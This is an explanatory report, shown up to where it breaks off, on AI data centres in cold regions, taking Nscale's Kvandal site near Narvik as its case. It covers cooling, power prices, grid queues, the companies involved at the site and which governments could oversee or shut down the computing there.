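# Data centres in cold climates and who can oversee the computing inside them

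## How large AI data centres work and what overseeing one involves

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The United States has the most, but companies are also building large ones in cold places with plenty of electricity, such as Norway, Finland and Quebec. A foreign company often owns the computers there, and a second foreign company often rents them. So if governments want to know what powerful AI systems people are building, and perhaps to stop some of them, it isn't obvious who should oversee a given site. The host country, where the data centre stands, has a claim to the job. So does the home country, where the company running the site has its headquarters, and it may get help from the country that supplies the chips. Another option is to give the job to international inspectors.

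Compute is the capacity of AI chips to do calculations. Frontier compute means clusters of chips large enough to train or serve the most capable AI models of the day.

The British company Nscale is building a data centre at Kvandal, near Narvik in northern Norway. It is a good example because many parties have a stake in it.

### From the grid to the waste heat

Electricity comes from the grid through a substation, with diesel generators as backup. Most of the electricity goes to racks, cabinets a little over two metres tall that hold the AI chips. The chips are often graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American firm Nvidia. One common Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 kilowatts for a rack in an ordinary data centre. Those figures come from *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks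 the industry's chips and buildings.

Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. A liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. The water carries it to chillers, essentially very large refrigerators, which release it outdoors. According to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), less than half of the electricity goes to the chips, and cooling uses much of the rest.

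IT power is the electricity the computers alone draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). Epoch AI's *Methodology* calculates it by multiplying the number of chips by the server power each one needs, then adding 14% for the other computing equipment. A thousand of the Nvidia racks above would draw 1,000 × 100 kilowatts × 1.14, or 114 MW. For Kvandal, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* projects 92 MW by the end of 2026, though none of the buildings seemed to be running as of July that year.

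Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total electricity use divided by what its computers use. Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.4 at peak load for companies other than the few largest cloud companies. At that ratio, 92 MW of IT power at Kvandal would need about 129 MW from the grid. Nscale gives 230 MW for the full campus but doesn't specify whether that is IT power or total power.

Cold weather lowers PUE, but engineering seems to matter at least as much. The industry average in 2026 was 1.52, and large new facilities routinely report 1.3 or lower, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026). Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* lists a PUE of 1.10 for the company's campus at Hamina, Finland, over the twelve months to early 2025. Google's three campuses in central Ohio, where the climate is warmer, had PUEs of 1.04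 to 1.06.

Free cooling means removing heat with outside air or cold water instead of refrigeration, though the fans and pumps still use electricity. It is usually measured in hours. TechRadar's *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year* reported that Amazon cools its data centres with air 90% of the time. That leaves 876 of the year's 8,760 hours, about five weeks, when air alone isn't enough. *Nscale vil kjøle ned datasenteret i Narvik med sjøvann* (Seglsten, 2026) described Nscale's plan to cool its Narvik data centre with seawater, using a pumping station and a heat-exchange plant by the boat harbour at Bjerkvik. Nscale thinks this could cut electricity use considerably.

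Analysts use a separate measure for how much computing a site can do, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI takes the H100's peak speed as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second, using 8-bit numbers. It projects 5.25 × 10²⁰ per second for Kvandal by the end of 2026, or about 265,000 H100e. The actual number of chips will be far smaller. Nscale (2026) announced in April that a little over 30,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips would go into the campus in 2027. If Epoch AI's estimate is based on those chips, each one counts as almost nine H100s. The 2027 date makes Epoch AI's projection for the end of 2026 look optimistic.

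### Training and serving users

The chips do two kinds of work. During training, a model, such as the one behind a chatbot, learns patterns from enormous amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model to answer users' requests. Ostrovsky puts a recent frontier training run at around 10²⁶ calculations and a single chatbot answer at around 10¹⁴, a trillion times fewer. At its projected peak speed, Kvandal would finish that training run in 53 hours. Real runs fall well short of peak speed, but at a third of it the run would still take only about a week.

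Users don't wait for replies during a training run, so the cluster's distance from the model's eventual users hardly matters. Serving the model is a bit more sensitive to distance, because every request has to travel to the data centre and back, but the delay is small. Epoch AI calculates that a signal covers 2,500 kilometres of fibre in 12.5 milliseconds, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand words. A distant site can reply fast enough for chatbots, but perhaps not for self-driving cars and some video games.

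Training works poorly when the chips are far apart, because they have to exchange results constantly. Links between separate data centres also add points of failure. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected companies to keep training mostly at single sites for the next two years, but it wasn't confident, since spreading a training run over several sites lets a company use spare power wherever it finds some.

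Oversight is harder because operators can use the same cluster for both jobs, and Nscale sells its capacity for both. A rule that covers only big final training runs would also miss most of the compute developers use. Epoch AI's researchers found that the final training run made up less than a quarter of research and development compute at each of three companies they studied (OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai). The rest went on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models.

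### Who is who at one site

Several companies are usually behind a single data centre, partly because data centres sell two kinds of service. In colocation, the customer rents space, power and cooling and brings its own machines. In GPU rental, the provider owns the chips and the customer uses them over the internet. Aker Narvik Holding and Nscale's *Simplified notification of a concentration* (2025), a merger filing to Norway's competition authority, covers both services and lists one company for the Narvik data centre and another for its GPUs.

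The companies involved at Kvandal have changed quickly. In the summer of 2025, Nscale planned to split ownership of the site equally with the Norwegian investment group Aker, whose companies held the land, and OpenAI was to be the first big customer. Bloomberg's *UK's Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025) reported that by September Aker had agreed to put $285 million in cash and land into Nscale for a 9.3% stake. By the following April, the joint venture had ended and Nscale was managing the project alone, with Microsoft as its customer. In July, Nscale set up a new company, Nordscale, with the regional energy group Nordkraft to run the facilities day to day (Nscale, 2026).

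| Party | At Kvandal | What it can do | Government with the most direct hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Aker's companies in 2025; Aker then agreed to put the land into Nscale | Set terms for use of the ground | Norway |
| Operator | Nordscale (51% Nscale, 49% Nordkraft) for the facilities; Nscale for the cloud service | Let inspectors in, shut down cooling and power | Norway, and Britain through Nscale |
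| Chip owner | Probably Nscale | Keep usage records, cut off a customer | Britain |
| Tenant | Probably Microsoft | Decide what the chips compute | United States |
| Grid company | Nordkraft in the region, Statnett nationally | Refuse or cut the connection | Norway |

The tenant is the least certain entry. *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) named OpenAI as the customer on September 2, 2026, but The Next Web (2026) named Microsoft two days later. A Microsoft executive put his name to Nscale's April announcement, which is better evidence than either news story. OpenAI might still be using some of the chips through Microsoft. Outsiders would struggle to find out because, as Epoch AI points out, cloud companies and AI developers often keep these arrangements secret.

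Even the Norwegian entries are partly foreign. Local municipalities and the Swedish energy company Jämtkraft own Nordkraft. Lenders also have some influence. The Next Web reported that four banks and Norway's state export finance agency had committed $790 million in debt for Narvik.

### Two bases of jurisdiction

A government needs legal grounds to give orders to any of these parties. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains the two that are relevant here. Territorial jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over what happens on its soil, and nationality jurisdiction is its legal authority over its own companies and citizens, even when they act abroad. Norway has the territorial claim to everything at Kvandal. Britain can claim authority over Nscale by nationality, and the United States over Microsoft.

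States also use the nationality claim, though it is less familiar. The United States and China have both passed laws that require their companies to hand over data on request, wherever it is stored. Richardson and colleagues call the operator a "jurisdictional hook" because a government can reach computing on foreign soil by giving orders to a company at home.

However, several governments can claim the same building at once, and a claim does not guarantee control. The same researchers stress that which government gets its way depends on enforcement power, whether the company cooperates and what the governments have already agreed between themselves.

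### Why regulators look at compute

It may seem odd to start with buildings and chips when the worry is about software. The standard defence of doing so dates from February 2024, when Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared compute with the other things that go into an AI system. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argued that four properties make them easier to govern:

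- Large-scale AI work needs thousands of chips and a lot of power, usually in one place, so outsiders can detect it.
- Whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it.
- Officials can count chips and look up how fast they are.
- Very few firms make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML built, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs.

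That picture dates from early 2024 and is now partly out of date. The point about detection is stronger, because the largest data centres have grown and are hard to miss. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the leading data centres of mid-2024 at about 100,000 H100e, and its *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power at a single site has since doubled every ten months. Nvidia's share of the GPU market, however, overstates how concentrated the supply of AI chips is, because Google and Amazon also fill data centres with chips of their own design.

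Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that better algorithms let developers do more with less compute, that some small specialised models could be dangerous, and that tight controls give people a reason to evade them. They also noted that a single copy of a finished model can run on relatively little hardware, which makes it very hard to find. So their argument applies much better to training models than to using them.

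### The four tasks of oversight

Overseeing a data centre comes down to four tasks:

1. Knowing that the site exists.
2. Knowing its size.
3. Knowing what it computes.
4. Being able to stop it.

Any compute agreement, meaning a treaty or other arrangement between states to limit, report or inspect AI computing, would depend on at least some of these. Verification means checking by agreed methods that a state or company is keeping its commitments on AI. It involves knowing what computing is taking place, while stopping that computing is enforcement.

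Large data centres are usually easy to find. Their cooling equipment is visible in satellite pictures, and in Norway the grid operator, Statnett, learns of a project long before then because developers have to queue for capacity. Fenstad reported that Nscale has asked Statnett for one gigawatt for another site, in Helgeland. Sastry and colleagues warned that someone could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, although as of 2024 nobody had shown this for an AI supercomputer.

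Estimating a data centre's size takes more work. An electricity meter at the grid connection measures total power, which an inspector can divide by PUE to get IT power. The result understates capacity, since Epoch AI estimates that sites draw only 60–80% of their capacity on average. To convert megawatts to H100e, the inspector also needs to know which chips are inside, because H100e per megawatt can differ several times over between chip generations, as the Rubin figures show.

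Learning what a site computes is harder still, because the building and its chip count don't show which models are running. Somebody with access to the machines has to keep records and report them, which raises a privacy problem. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) examines this problem under American constitutional law and notes that some monitoring schemes would need access to users' encrypted data, or would force companies to build in a way of decrypting it.

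Cutting the power to a site stops the computing inside, but it also cuts off every harmless customer in the building. A cloud provider can shut out one tenant and leave the others alone. This is part of why *Governing Through the Cloud* proposed in 2024 that compute providers should secure AI systems, keep records, verify claims and enforce rules. The country that exports the chips has less power to intervene once they have shipped. Heim and Egan note in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that it controls the chips' first destination but has no direct control over where they go next.

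Norway could probably find the Kvandal site, measure its power use and switch it off without foreign help, but it would need help from Nscale or Microsoft to learn what the site computes.

The same split between the country where a data centre stands and the country its owner comes from can arise across the cold regions where developers are building or planning large sites. The main ones are Norway, Sweden, Finland and Iceland in northern Europe, Quebec in Canada, and Inner Mongolia in northern China. In Finland alone, *Our blueprint for responsible clean energy growth in Finland* (Frances and Vens, 2026) announced new Google investments in Hamina, Kajaani, Muhos and Vaala.

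## What draws computing clusters to cold places

People commonly give four reasons why companies put AI data centres in places like Narvik and Quebec. Cold air and water make cooling cheap. Electricity costs less than elsewhere. The grid can connect a big new customer sooner. The host countries also offer stable politics, data-protection law, low-carbon power and sometimes low taxes. Cold seems to be worth the least money of these, although it is the most obvious.

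### How the heat gets out

Heat flows by itself only from warmer things to cooler ones, so free cooling works only when the air or water outside is cool enough. The rest of the time a data centre needs its chillers, whose compressors use far more electricity than fans and pumps. Cold weather saves money mainly because the compressors can stay off.

In an air-cooled hall, fans pull cool air through the servers and across finned metal blocks on the chips. Partitions keep the hot air that comes out away from the cool supply. With free cooling, fans blow the hot air outdoors and draw fresh air in through filters. In winter the operator mixes some of the hot air back in, because air far below freezing can cause condensation. Where the outdoor air is dusty or salty, a heat exchanger can pass the heat outside without mixing indoor and outdoor air.

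Air doesn't hold much heat, though. A rack that draws over 100 kilowatts would need an impractical amount of it, so the newest AI racks use liquid-cooled metal plates instead. Once the heat has reached the water, the operator still has to get it out of the building. There are four main ways to do that:

- A dry cooler is a large radiator with fans. It works only if the outdoor air is cooler than the water.
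- A cooling tower lets some of the water evaporate, which removes heat even in fairly warm weather but uses up water.
- A chiller works in almost any weather but uses the most electricity.
- A seawater plant uses the sea instead of the air.

In a seawater cooling plant, pumps bring up water from below the surface, where the temperature changes less over the year. The seawater flows along one side of thin metal plates while the data centre's fresh water flows along the other. Heat passes through the plates into the seawater, and the plates protect the indoor pipes from salt. The seawater then returns to the sea a little warmer. The pumps need much less power than compressors would, but the operator has to keep mussels and seaweed out of the intake and use metals that resist corrosion. Nscale's planned plant at Bjerkvik would presumably work like this.

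### Warm-water cooling

A cold plate sits directly on the chip, so its water can be much warmer than the air in an older server hall and still cool the chip. In January 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company's Rubin systems could be cooled with water at 45°C, without chillers. Nscale plans to install Rubin chips at Kvandal.

If a dry cooler can bring water to within 5 to 10°C of the outdoor temperature, cooling water to 45°C requires outdoor air no hotter than 35 to 40°C. Narvik is always cooler than that, and so is Frankfurt on nearly every day of the year. The cooler would have trouble in Dallas on the hottest afternoons and in Abu Dhabi for much of the summer. Warm-water cooling therefore removes most of Narvik's advantage over Frankfurt and a good part of its advantage over Dallas, but less of its advantage over the Gulf.

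Saunavaara, Laine and colleagues, in *10 Things to learn from the Nordic Data Center industry*, wrote that the partial shift to liquid cooling does not make cold climates less important, because data centres there can sell their heat. Air-cooled halls give off heat at about 30 to 40°C, and liquid cooling can deliver it hotter, which suits the district heating networks that warm homes in Finland, Sweden and Denmark. This is a real benefit, but it requires a nearby heating network, which a remote site may not have. Saunavaara and colleagues don't put a value on it, and several of them belong to industry bodies.

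Cooling and ventilation reportedly take 30–55% of a data centre's energy, typically. If the rest all went to the computers, the PUE would be between 1.4 and 2.2. Older data centres have similar figures, but large new ones have much lower PUEs, so they have less cooling energy to save.

NVE's *Metode for framskriving av strømforbruk i datasentre* (2026), a note on forecasting from Norway's energy directorate, makes a more careful case for cold. It gives a PUE below 1.5 for new, efficient data centres and says that PUE can come down towards 1 in a cool climate like the Nordic one. But Epoch AI notes that Google averaged 1.09 across all its data centres in 2025, so even perfect sites, with a PUE of exactly 1, would lower its average by only 0.09. Google's Finnish campus also isn't its most efficient, as the figures for Hamina and Ohio showed. A company with a PUE of 1.4 has more to gain from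 moving north, though it could get much of that benefit by building a better data centre where it is.

The best reason to build in a cold place may be to run more computers on the same grid connection, rather than to lower the electricity bill. Cooling uses the most power on hot days, and the connection has to be large enough for those days. With a 120 MW connection, a site with a peak PUE of 1.2 can run 100 MW of computers. If cool summers lower the peak to 1.1, the same connection can run 109 MW. That 9% gain is valuable where developers can't get a bigger connection at any price.

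### What each advantage is worth

Suppose a company runs a data centre with 100 MW of IT power at full load all year (8,760 hours), pays $50 per megawatt-hour (MWh) for electricity, and writes off its computing equipment in equal amounts over five years. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networking. So 100 MW needs about $2.6 billion of computing equipment.

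| Advantage | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| PUE of 1.1 instead of 1.2 | 100 MW × 0.1 × 8,760 hours = 88 GWh, at $50/MWh | $4.4 million a year |
| Power cheaper by $30/MWh, at PUE 1.1 | 100 MW × 1.1 × 8,760 hours = 964 GWh, at $30/MWh | $29 million a year |
| Opening one month sooner | $2.6 billion ÷ 60 months | $43 million, once |

A month's delay costs as much as better cooling saves in ten years or cheaper power saves in 18 months. Over the equipment's five-year life, the $30 discount saves about $145 million, as much as a little over three months of delay costs. So on these assumptions, a developer should prefer the site with cheap power only if it opens no more than about three months after the expensive one.

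The chips cost much more than the electricity. At $50/MWh, the whole site's power bill is about $48 million a year, while the equipment loses $520 million in value.

NVE estimates that Norwegian data centres use 70% of the grid capacity they reserve. At that load, both electricity savings would be 30% smaller, which makes delay look even worse by comparison. The $43 million figure applies only if the company has already bought the chips and has nowhere else to put them. A developer who hears about a delay early can postpone the order or send the chips to another site, and nobody buys chips five years before a building is ready. However, the figure leaves out interest, the idle building, and the profit the company hoped to make from customers, so the true cost of a month's delay could be well below or well above $43 million.

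All this tells us that fast grid access is valuable. It doesn't tell us that cold places have it.

### Power prices and taxes

Norway has five electricity price zones because the lines between regions can't always carry as much power as buyers want. The north has plenty of hydropower and few people, so some of its power can't leave the region, and the price drops. In the first quarter of 2025, the average price was 8 øre per kilowatt-hour in northern Norway (about €7/MWh at 11.5 kroner to the euro) and 64 to 78 øre in the south, according to NVE's power market report, *Kraftsituasjonen*. NVE reported that the northern price fell to 4.9 øre in the second quarter, the lowest in Europe, and to 3.5 øre (about €3/MWh) in the third, when the price in the south-west was 79 øre.

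Norway has a scheme called Norgespris that offers households a fixed electricity price of 40 øre. Statistics Norway's *Lowest electricity price since 2020* shows that the scheme covered around 79% of consumption in the south-west and almost none in the north, where people had no reason to sign up.

If that third-quarter gap of 75.5 øre lasted a whole year, a 100 MW site in the north would save about $73 million compared with one in the south-west, at ten kroner to the dollar. That is more than twice the saving in the worked example, but less than the cost of two months' delay.

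The price gap is also unreliable. The monthly average price in northern Norway rose from €27/MWh in December 2025 to €71 in January 2026 and €86 in February, when France paid only €46. By May it had fallen to €36. In one week of late August, NVE's *Kraftsituasjonen veke 35* (2026) recorded prices of 12 øre in the north and 143 in the south-east. Central Norway, which had paid 11 øre in the third quarter of 2025, was paying 139.

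Rainfall explains much of this. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Fornybar Norge* reported that 2026 had so far been the driest year since 2010, with drought in central and southern Norway but reservoirs almost at record levels in the north. The war in Iran had also raised gas prices, which pushed up Norwegian power prices somewhat through the cables to the rest of Europe. A company that picks a site for its cheap hydropower therefore takes on some risk from the weather.

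Electricity usually costs more in northern Sweden and Finland than in northern Norway, but less than in Germany. For Monday, December 8, 2025, *Läget på elmarknaden* (2025), a weekly report from Sweden's energy regulator, Energimarknadsinspektionen, lists €23 for northern Norway, €42 for the northernmost Swedish zone, €45 for Finland and €71 for Germany. One day's prices are limited evidence, since the northern Swedish price was €70 the next day.

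Electricity Maps' *Electricity Grid Review 2025* puts Finland's average electricity price at €40.8/MWh in 2025, down from €46.1 in 2024. Most major European markets averaged more than €60 in 2025, according to the energy consultancy AleaSoft, so Finland was at least €19 cheaper than most of them. Finnish prices swing a lot, however. The price was €1,896/MWh for one hour in January 2024, and it was below zero for 465 hours in 2025.

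Iceland and Quebec are harder to compare because a data centre there doesn't normally pay an exchange price. In Iceland, large users mostly buy power on long-term contracts and often keep the terms private. The country has no power cable to other countries, so it is protected from European price spikes but can't import electricity in a dry year. Quebec's public utility, Hydro-Québec, charges large customers a regulated tariff, and the provincial government decides which big new loads get power.

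| Place | What a large buyer pays | What else affects the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Norway | €3/MWh in the third quarter of 2025, €86 in February 2026, about €10 in one week of August 2026 | Rainfall, and how much power the lines can carry south |
| Northern Sweden | €42 and €70/MWh on two successive days in December 2025 | Full electricity tax since 2023 |
| Finland | €40.8/MWh on average in 2025 | A decision to end the data-centre tax discount |
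| Iceland | A price set by long-term contract | No imports in a dry year |
| Quebec | A regulated tariff | Provincial approval for large loads |

Taxes can matter as much as the price of power. Saunavaara and colleagues found that energy taxes on data centres significantly affected how attractive the Nordic countries were compared with each other. Governments have since withdrawn some of the best deals. Sweden abolished its discount for data centres in July 2023. In 2025 Finland's government decided to end its own discount from the middle of 2026, which would raise the tax from 0.05 to 2.24 cents per kilowatt-hour. The increase of about €22/MWh would add €21 million a year to the 100 MW site's costs and is roughly equal to the gap between Finland's average price and €60/MWh. This comparison is rough, since other countries tax electricity too. Norway, by contrast, has cut electricity tax for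 businesses, according to the *Nordic Energy Markets Insights Report* (2026).

Data centres also don't pay exactly the spot price. Many large industrial users in Norway have long-term contracts, according to Renewable Energy Magazine's *Power generation in Norway is not keeping pace with rising demand* (2026), so a change in market prices affects them only when they renew. An operator who signed in a cheap year therefore has a better deal than a newcomer can get.

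### Is grid access really quick?

A grid reservation is a grid operator's promise of connection capacity to an unbuilt project. NVE estimates that the first building stage is finished five years after the reservation, on average. An AI data centre then needs about three more years to reach full operation. Some of the wait is for new power lines.

Getting a grid connection isn't quick, and the queue in Norway is getting longer. *Nordic data centres to support power demand growth* (Argus, 2026) reports that data centres had reserved 3.5 GW there in March 2026, with another 5.4 GW in the queue. By October they had reserved about 4.2 GW and the queue had grown to 8.8 GW, according to a Statnett analysis reported by Øvrebø (2026) in *Strømforbruket*. If all the reserved projects went ahead and used 70% of their capacity, they would consume about 26 terawatt-hours (26,000 gigawatt-hours) a year.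 All of Norway used 139 terawatt-hours in 2025.

Many of these projects will never be built. Reynir Jóhannesson, who runs the Norwegian data centre industry association, says the queue is long because joining it is free, and compares it to free lottery tickets (Røise, 2026, *Datasentrene sluker mer strøm enn hele Norden produserer*). NVE gives a project a 25% chance of being built if it only has a reservation, 50% once the company has decided to invest, and 75% once construction has started. NVE more or less admits that these numbers are rough guesses. Companies have cancelled few projects so far, but they shelved many of those planned in 2019.

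The companies that get connected quickly are mostly those that arrived early or took over a site with a strong grid connection. Saunavaara and colleagues describe how Nordic data centres have moved into old paper mills and mines, and how heavy industry left the region with unusually solid grids. A closed paper mill leaves behind a substation, power lines, and sometimes a supply of cooling water, but the number of such mills is limited.

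The problem is clearest in northern Norway. In April 2026 Statnett stopped connecting new industrial projects north of Svartisen, a glacier near the Arctic Circle, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Ekspert*. Kvandal is in this area. In the same publication, an analyst at the consultancy Thema said that new transmission lines take 8 to 15 years and that nobody had foreseen the data centres. Power is cheap in the north because the grid can't carry enough of it south, and the low price attracts large new customers, who then use up the local grid's capacity.

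Nordic grids could still connect data centres faster than the alternatives. Saunavaara and colleagues mention that the Netherlands and Singapore have both temporarily stopped new data centres, and a developer who can't build in Amsterdam may be willing to wait five years in Norway. But Enerdata's *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Statnett paused new reservations of grid capacity for data centres until August 2027 at the latest.

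A data centre might get around the queue by agreeing to switch off when power is short, because the grid operator could then connect it without building as much. Saunavaara and colleagues say that Nordic data centres can already earn money by disconnecting temporarily during disturbances. But Argus describes cloud and AI centres as customers that want power at all hours and don't react to its price. This may be because their equipment is so expensive. In the worked example, $520 million of equipment loses value every year, so an hour of idle chips costs far more than the electricity it saves. Agreeing to switch off might still make sense if it got the site open a few months sooner.

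### Law and politics

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, applies in Sweden and Finland as EU members and in Norway and Iceland through the European Economic Area. This gives these countries an advantage over Texas or the Gulf when the customer is a European bank or hospital, but not over Germany or Ireland, which have the same law.

Carbon rules help more. Saunavaara and colleagues argue that strict regulation is good for the Nordic industry, because rules on energy efficiency and heat reuse are easier and cheaper to meet there than in central Europe. This is an unusual argument from people close to an industry, but it makes sense. If every data centre in Europe has to reuse its heat, it will be easiest for those next to a district heating network. However, Saunavaara and colleagues also note a loophole. Some Nordic countries sell green electricity certificates, so operators in central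 Europe can buy them and call their power renewable without moving.

Stability is the hardest of these to test. Norway is a very stable democracy, but its policy on data centres changed quite fast. In March 2026 its government told Argus that it had no plans to stop treating all industries equally in the grid queue, and Statnett said that it was required to do so. Eight months later Statnett paused reservations for one sector, and the government has been planning a licensing scheme for data centres. Together with the Swedish and Finnish tax decisions, this suggests that political conditions in the north are generally predictable, but not especially so for this industry.

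### Where developers apply, and what siting studies find

The best evidence on what developers want comes from within Norway. All five of its price zones have the same national government and privacy law, and the whole country is fairly cool. The zones differ mainly in the price of power, which is by far the lowest in the north. If cheap power determined where developers wanted to build, the north would get the most applications.

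Øvrebø reports that interest from data centres is greatest in the south-east and south-west of Norway, even though power costs most there. Statnett attributes this to the south having more workers and better fibre-optic connections. In the second quarter of 2026, southern power cost 100–106 øre per kWh, or about €90/MWh, which NVE's *Kraftsituasjonen* described as closer to continental prices than a year earlier.

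This test has some problems. Applications are free, so they show what developers would like rather than what they will build. The stop north of Svartisen may have put people off applying there. The south is also nearer to customers, which matters more for ordinary cloud services than for training AI models, and Statnett's figures cover both. Still, it's hard to conclude from that queue that developers care most about the price of power.

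In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to predict where six large American firms would expand, based on company reports, policy documents and news stories from 2015 to 2025. A region scored higher if the texts about it were relevant and positive in tone. The predictions favoured places with renewable energy, good grids and fibre, a climate suited to cooling, and stable policy. They describe Google and Meta as guided by renewable energy and connectivity, and Microsoft and Oracle as guided by regulation and tax incentives.

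I wouldn't put much weight on this study. Its method measures what companies and journalists write about sites, and a company can cite cool air and clean power in a press release when it actually chose the site for a spare substation. The formula also oddly multiplies relevance by a tone score from −1 to +1 and treats the result as a share of probability, so a region with bad press could have a negative probability of getting a data centre. The study does help put the Nordic region in perspective. The biggest hubs in its projections for 2030 are Oregon, Virginia, Iowa, Texas and Ireland, each using more than 15 TWh a year. Statnett forecasts 28 TWh for the whole Nordic region that year, according to Argus.

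Saunavaara and colleagues give a similar list, based on industry experience rather than a statistical test: cold, power, fibre, skilled workers, taxes and helpful local councils. They say that new cables from Norway to Britain and the United States had a dramatic effect on the industry's growth in Norway. None of these sources compares the sites companies chose with similar ones they rejected, so we can't tell from them how much each factor matters.

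### How long will the power stay cheap?

In most forecasts, the electricity surplus shrinks. Svenska kraftnät's *Aktuella tendenser i kraftsystemet* (2026), a study by Sweden's grid operator, projects that the Nordic surplus will fall from 53 TWh in 2026 to 29 TWh in 2030. In the northernmost Swedish zone, a surplus of 14 TWh becomes a deficit of 1 TWh. Prices in northern and southern Sweden move closer together as a result. The figures are averages over 35 years of past weather, and under the weather of some of those years, the whole region runs short.

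Svenska kraftnät describes the study as a planning exercise, not a forecast. The study deliberately assumes high demand to find where the grid would come under strain. Swedish consumption grows by 40 TWh in the study, of which industry accounts for 14, hydrogen production for 13 and data centres for only 6. Hydrogen projects are often delayed, and Svenska kraftnät has already cut its assumption for Swedish demand in 2029 by 12 TWh since the previous edition. If hydrogen projects are delayed again, northern Sweden could have cheap power for longer.

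The outlook for Norway's power supply is tighter. In December 2026 the Norwegian advisory company DNV projected that the country would go from net exports of 23 TWh in 2025 to net imports of about 1 TWh in 2032 (Pedersen, 2026, *Data centres could push Norway into a power deficit by 2032*). DNV expects demand to grow by 28 TWh between 2025 and 2035, but generation by only 11 TWh. Data centres account for about a third of the growth in demand, even though DNV assumes that only around 12% of proposed projects will go ahead. It thinks electricity prices for businesses could double between 2025 and 2030.

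In a year of deficit, Norway would import more power than it exports, so its prices would depend more on its neighbours', but a deficit doesn't mean blackouts. NVE (2026) makes a less dramatic projection but also expects both the yearly balance and the margin at peak hours to weaken. It notes that in 2025 data centres added 1 TWh of consumption, while new power plants added about 0.6 TWh of production. According to Pedersen, NVE expects the surplus in a year of typical weather to fall from around 15 TWh to 4 TWh by 2030. Its October scenarios include a deficit of 4 TWh if demand grows fast and nobody builds new wind power.

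Optimists and pessimists disagree most about wind power. Statkraft, Norway's state-owned power company, thinks that data centres could use up to 16% of the country's electricity in 2050 and that a large expansion of onshore wind could supply it, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Større vindkraftutbygging kan forsyne de nye datasentrene, ifølge Statkraft* (2026). Statkraft would profit from building it, but DNV agrees that onshore wind is the quickest and cheapest option. However, hardly anyone is building any. Renewable Energy Magazine reports that Norway licensed one new onshore wind project in 2026, of 40 MW, the first in nine years. DNV largely blames opposition from municipalities. Even if those turbines ran at full power all year, they would supply only about a third of what our 100 MW data centre uses.

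Prices in the north could also rise without ending its advantage, which depends on how they compare with prices elsewhere. Norway's energy ministry told Argus that it still expects Nordic prices to stay below those in northern Europe. In Svenska kraftnät's study, northern Norway remains the cheapest zone. The Thema analyst expects prices there to approach those in the rest of the Nordic region by 2030, which would still leave them lower than in most of Europe in a normal year. This winter may not be normal. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Historisk lavt nivå i vannmagasinene* (2026) reported in late November that reservoirs were historically low and that an analyst had warned prices could become extreme.

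I think the cheap power will probably last long enough for operators to recoup the cost of the chips they are installing now, but not much longer for newcomers. A cluster that opens in 2027 and writes off its equipment over five years will finish doing so in 2032, the year of DNV's forecast deficit. Even if the power price doubled from $50 to $100/MWh, the 100 MW site would pay about $48 million more a year, slightly more than what it writes off on equipment in a month. That increase is unlikely to make a company abandon a working data centre, but it could easily make one reconsider building another there.

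### Warm places with plenty of energy

Companies are building huge data centres in hot places such as Texas and the Gulf, which suggests that a cold climate doesn't matter much in choosing a site.

Texas has a large, varied power system with its own grid. Chen and colleagues compared the electricity that data centres would need in 2030 with each region's generating capacity. The ratio stayed below 0.10 in Texas but approached 0.5 in Ireland. They also credit Texas with competitive prices and an efficient process for connecting new customers.

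Texas also has natural gas, so a developer doesn't always have to wait for the grid. According to Epoch AI, some data centres generate their own power so that they can open before they connect to the grid. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has gas turbines next to the buildings. Each building needs about 147 MW in total, more than Epoch AI projects all of Kvandal will need at the end of 2026. If opening a month earlier is worth $43 million, paying extra for gas and chillers to open six months early is a good deal. Norway also produces a lot of gas, but a developer who burned it in Narvik would give up the low-carbon power that is one of the main reasons to go there.

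The Gulf states have cheap energy, plenty of land, and governments willing to help pay for data centres. Chen and colleagues list financial incentives and state-led investment as the region's main attractions. Cooling is harder there than almost anywhere else. But if the heat raised a site's PUE by 0.3 compared with one in Norway, the extra electricity would cost about $13 million a year at $50/MWh, which a fairly small government subsidy could cover.

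## The case for oversight by the host country

A company can choose between Narvik, Texas and the Gulf before it builds a data centre, but it can't move the data centre afterwards. It needs land, planning permission and a grid connection to build, then electricity every hour of the year to operate, and the host country controls all of these. The host country can also send officials inside, which no other government can do without its permission. These powers are the basic argument for giving it the job of oversight. Norway is a good test of this argument because it has regulated data centres since 2025 and now plans to license them.

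### Why the host is in a strong position

Chips are easier to move than buildings, but they are useless until they reach another place with enough power and cooling. In the earlier example of a 100 MW data centre, a month of idle equipment cost about $43 million, so a government that can credibly threaten to close such a site has substantial leverage over its owner.

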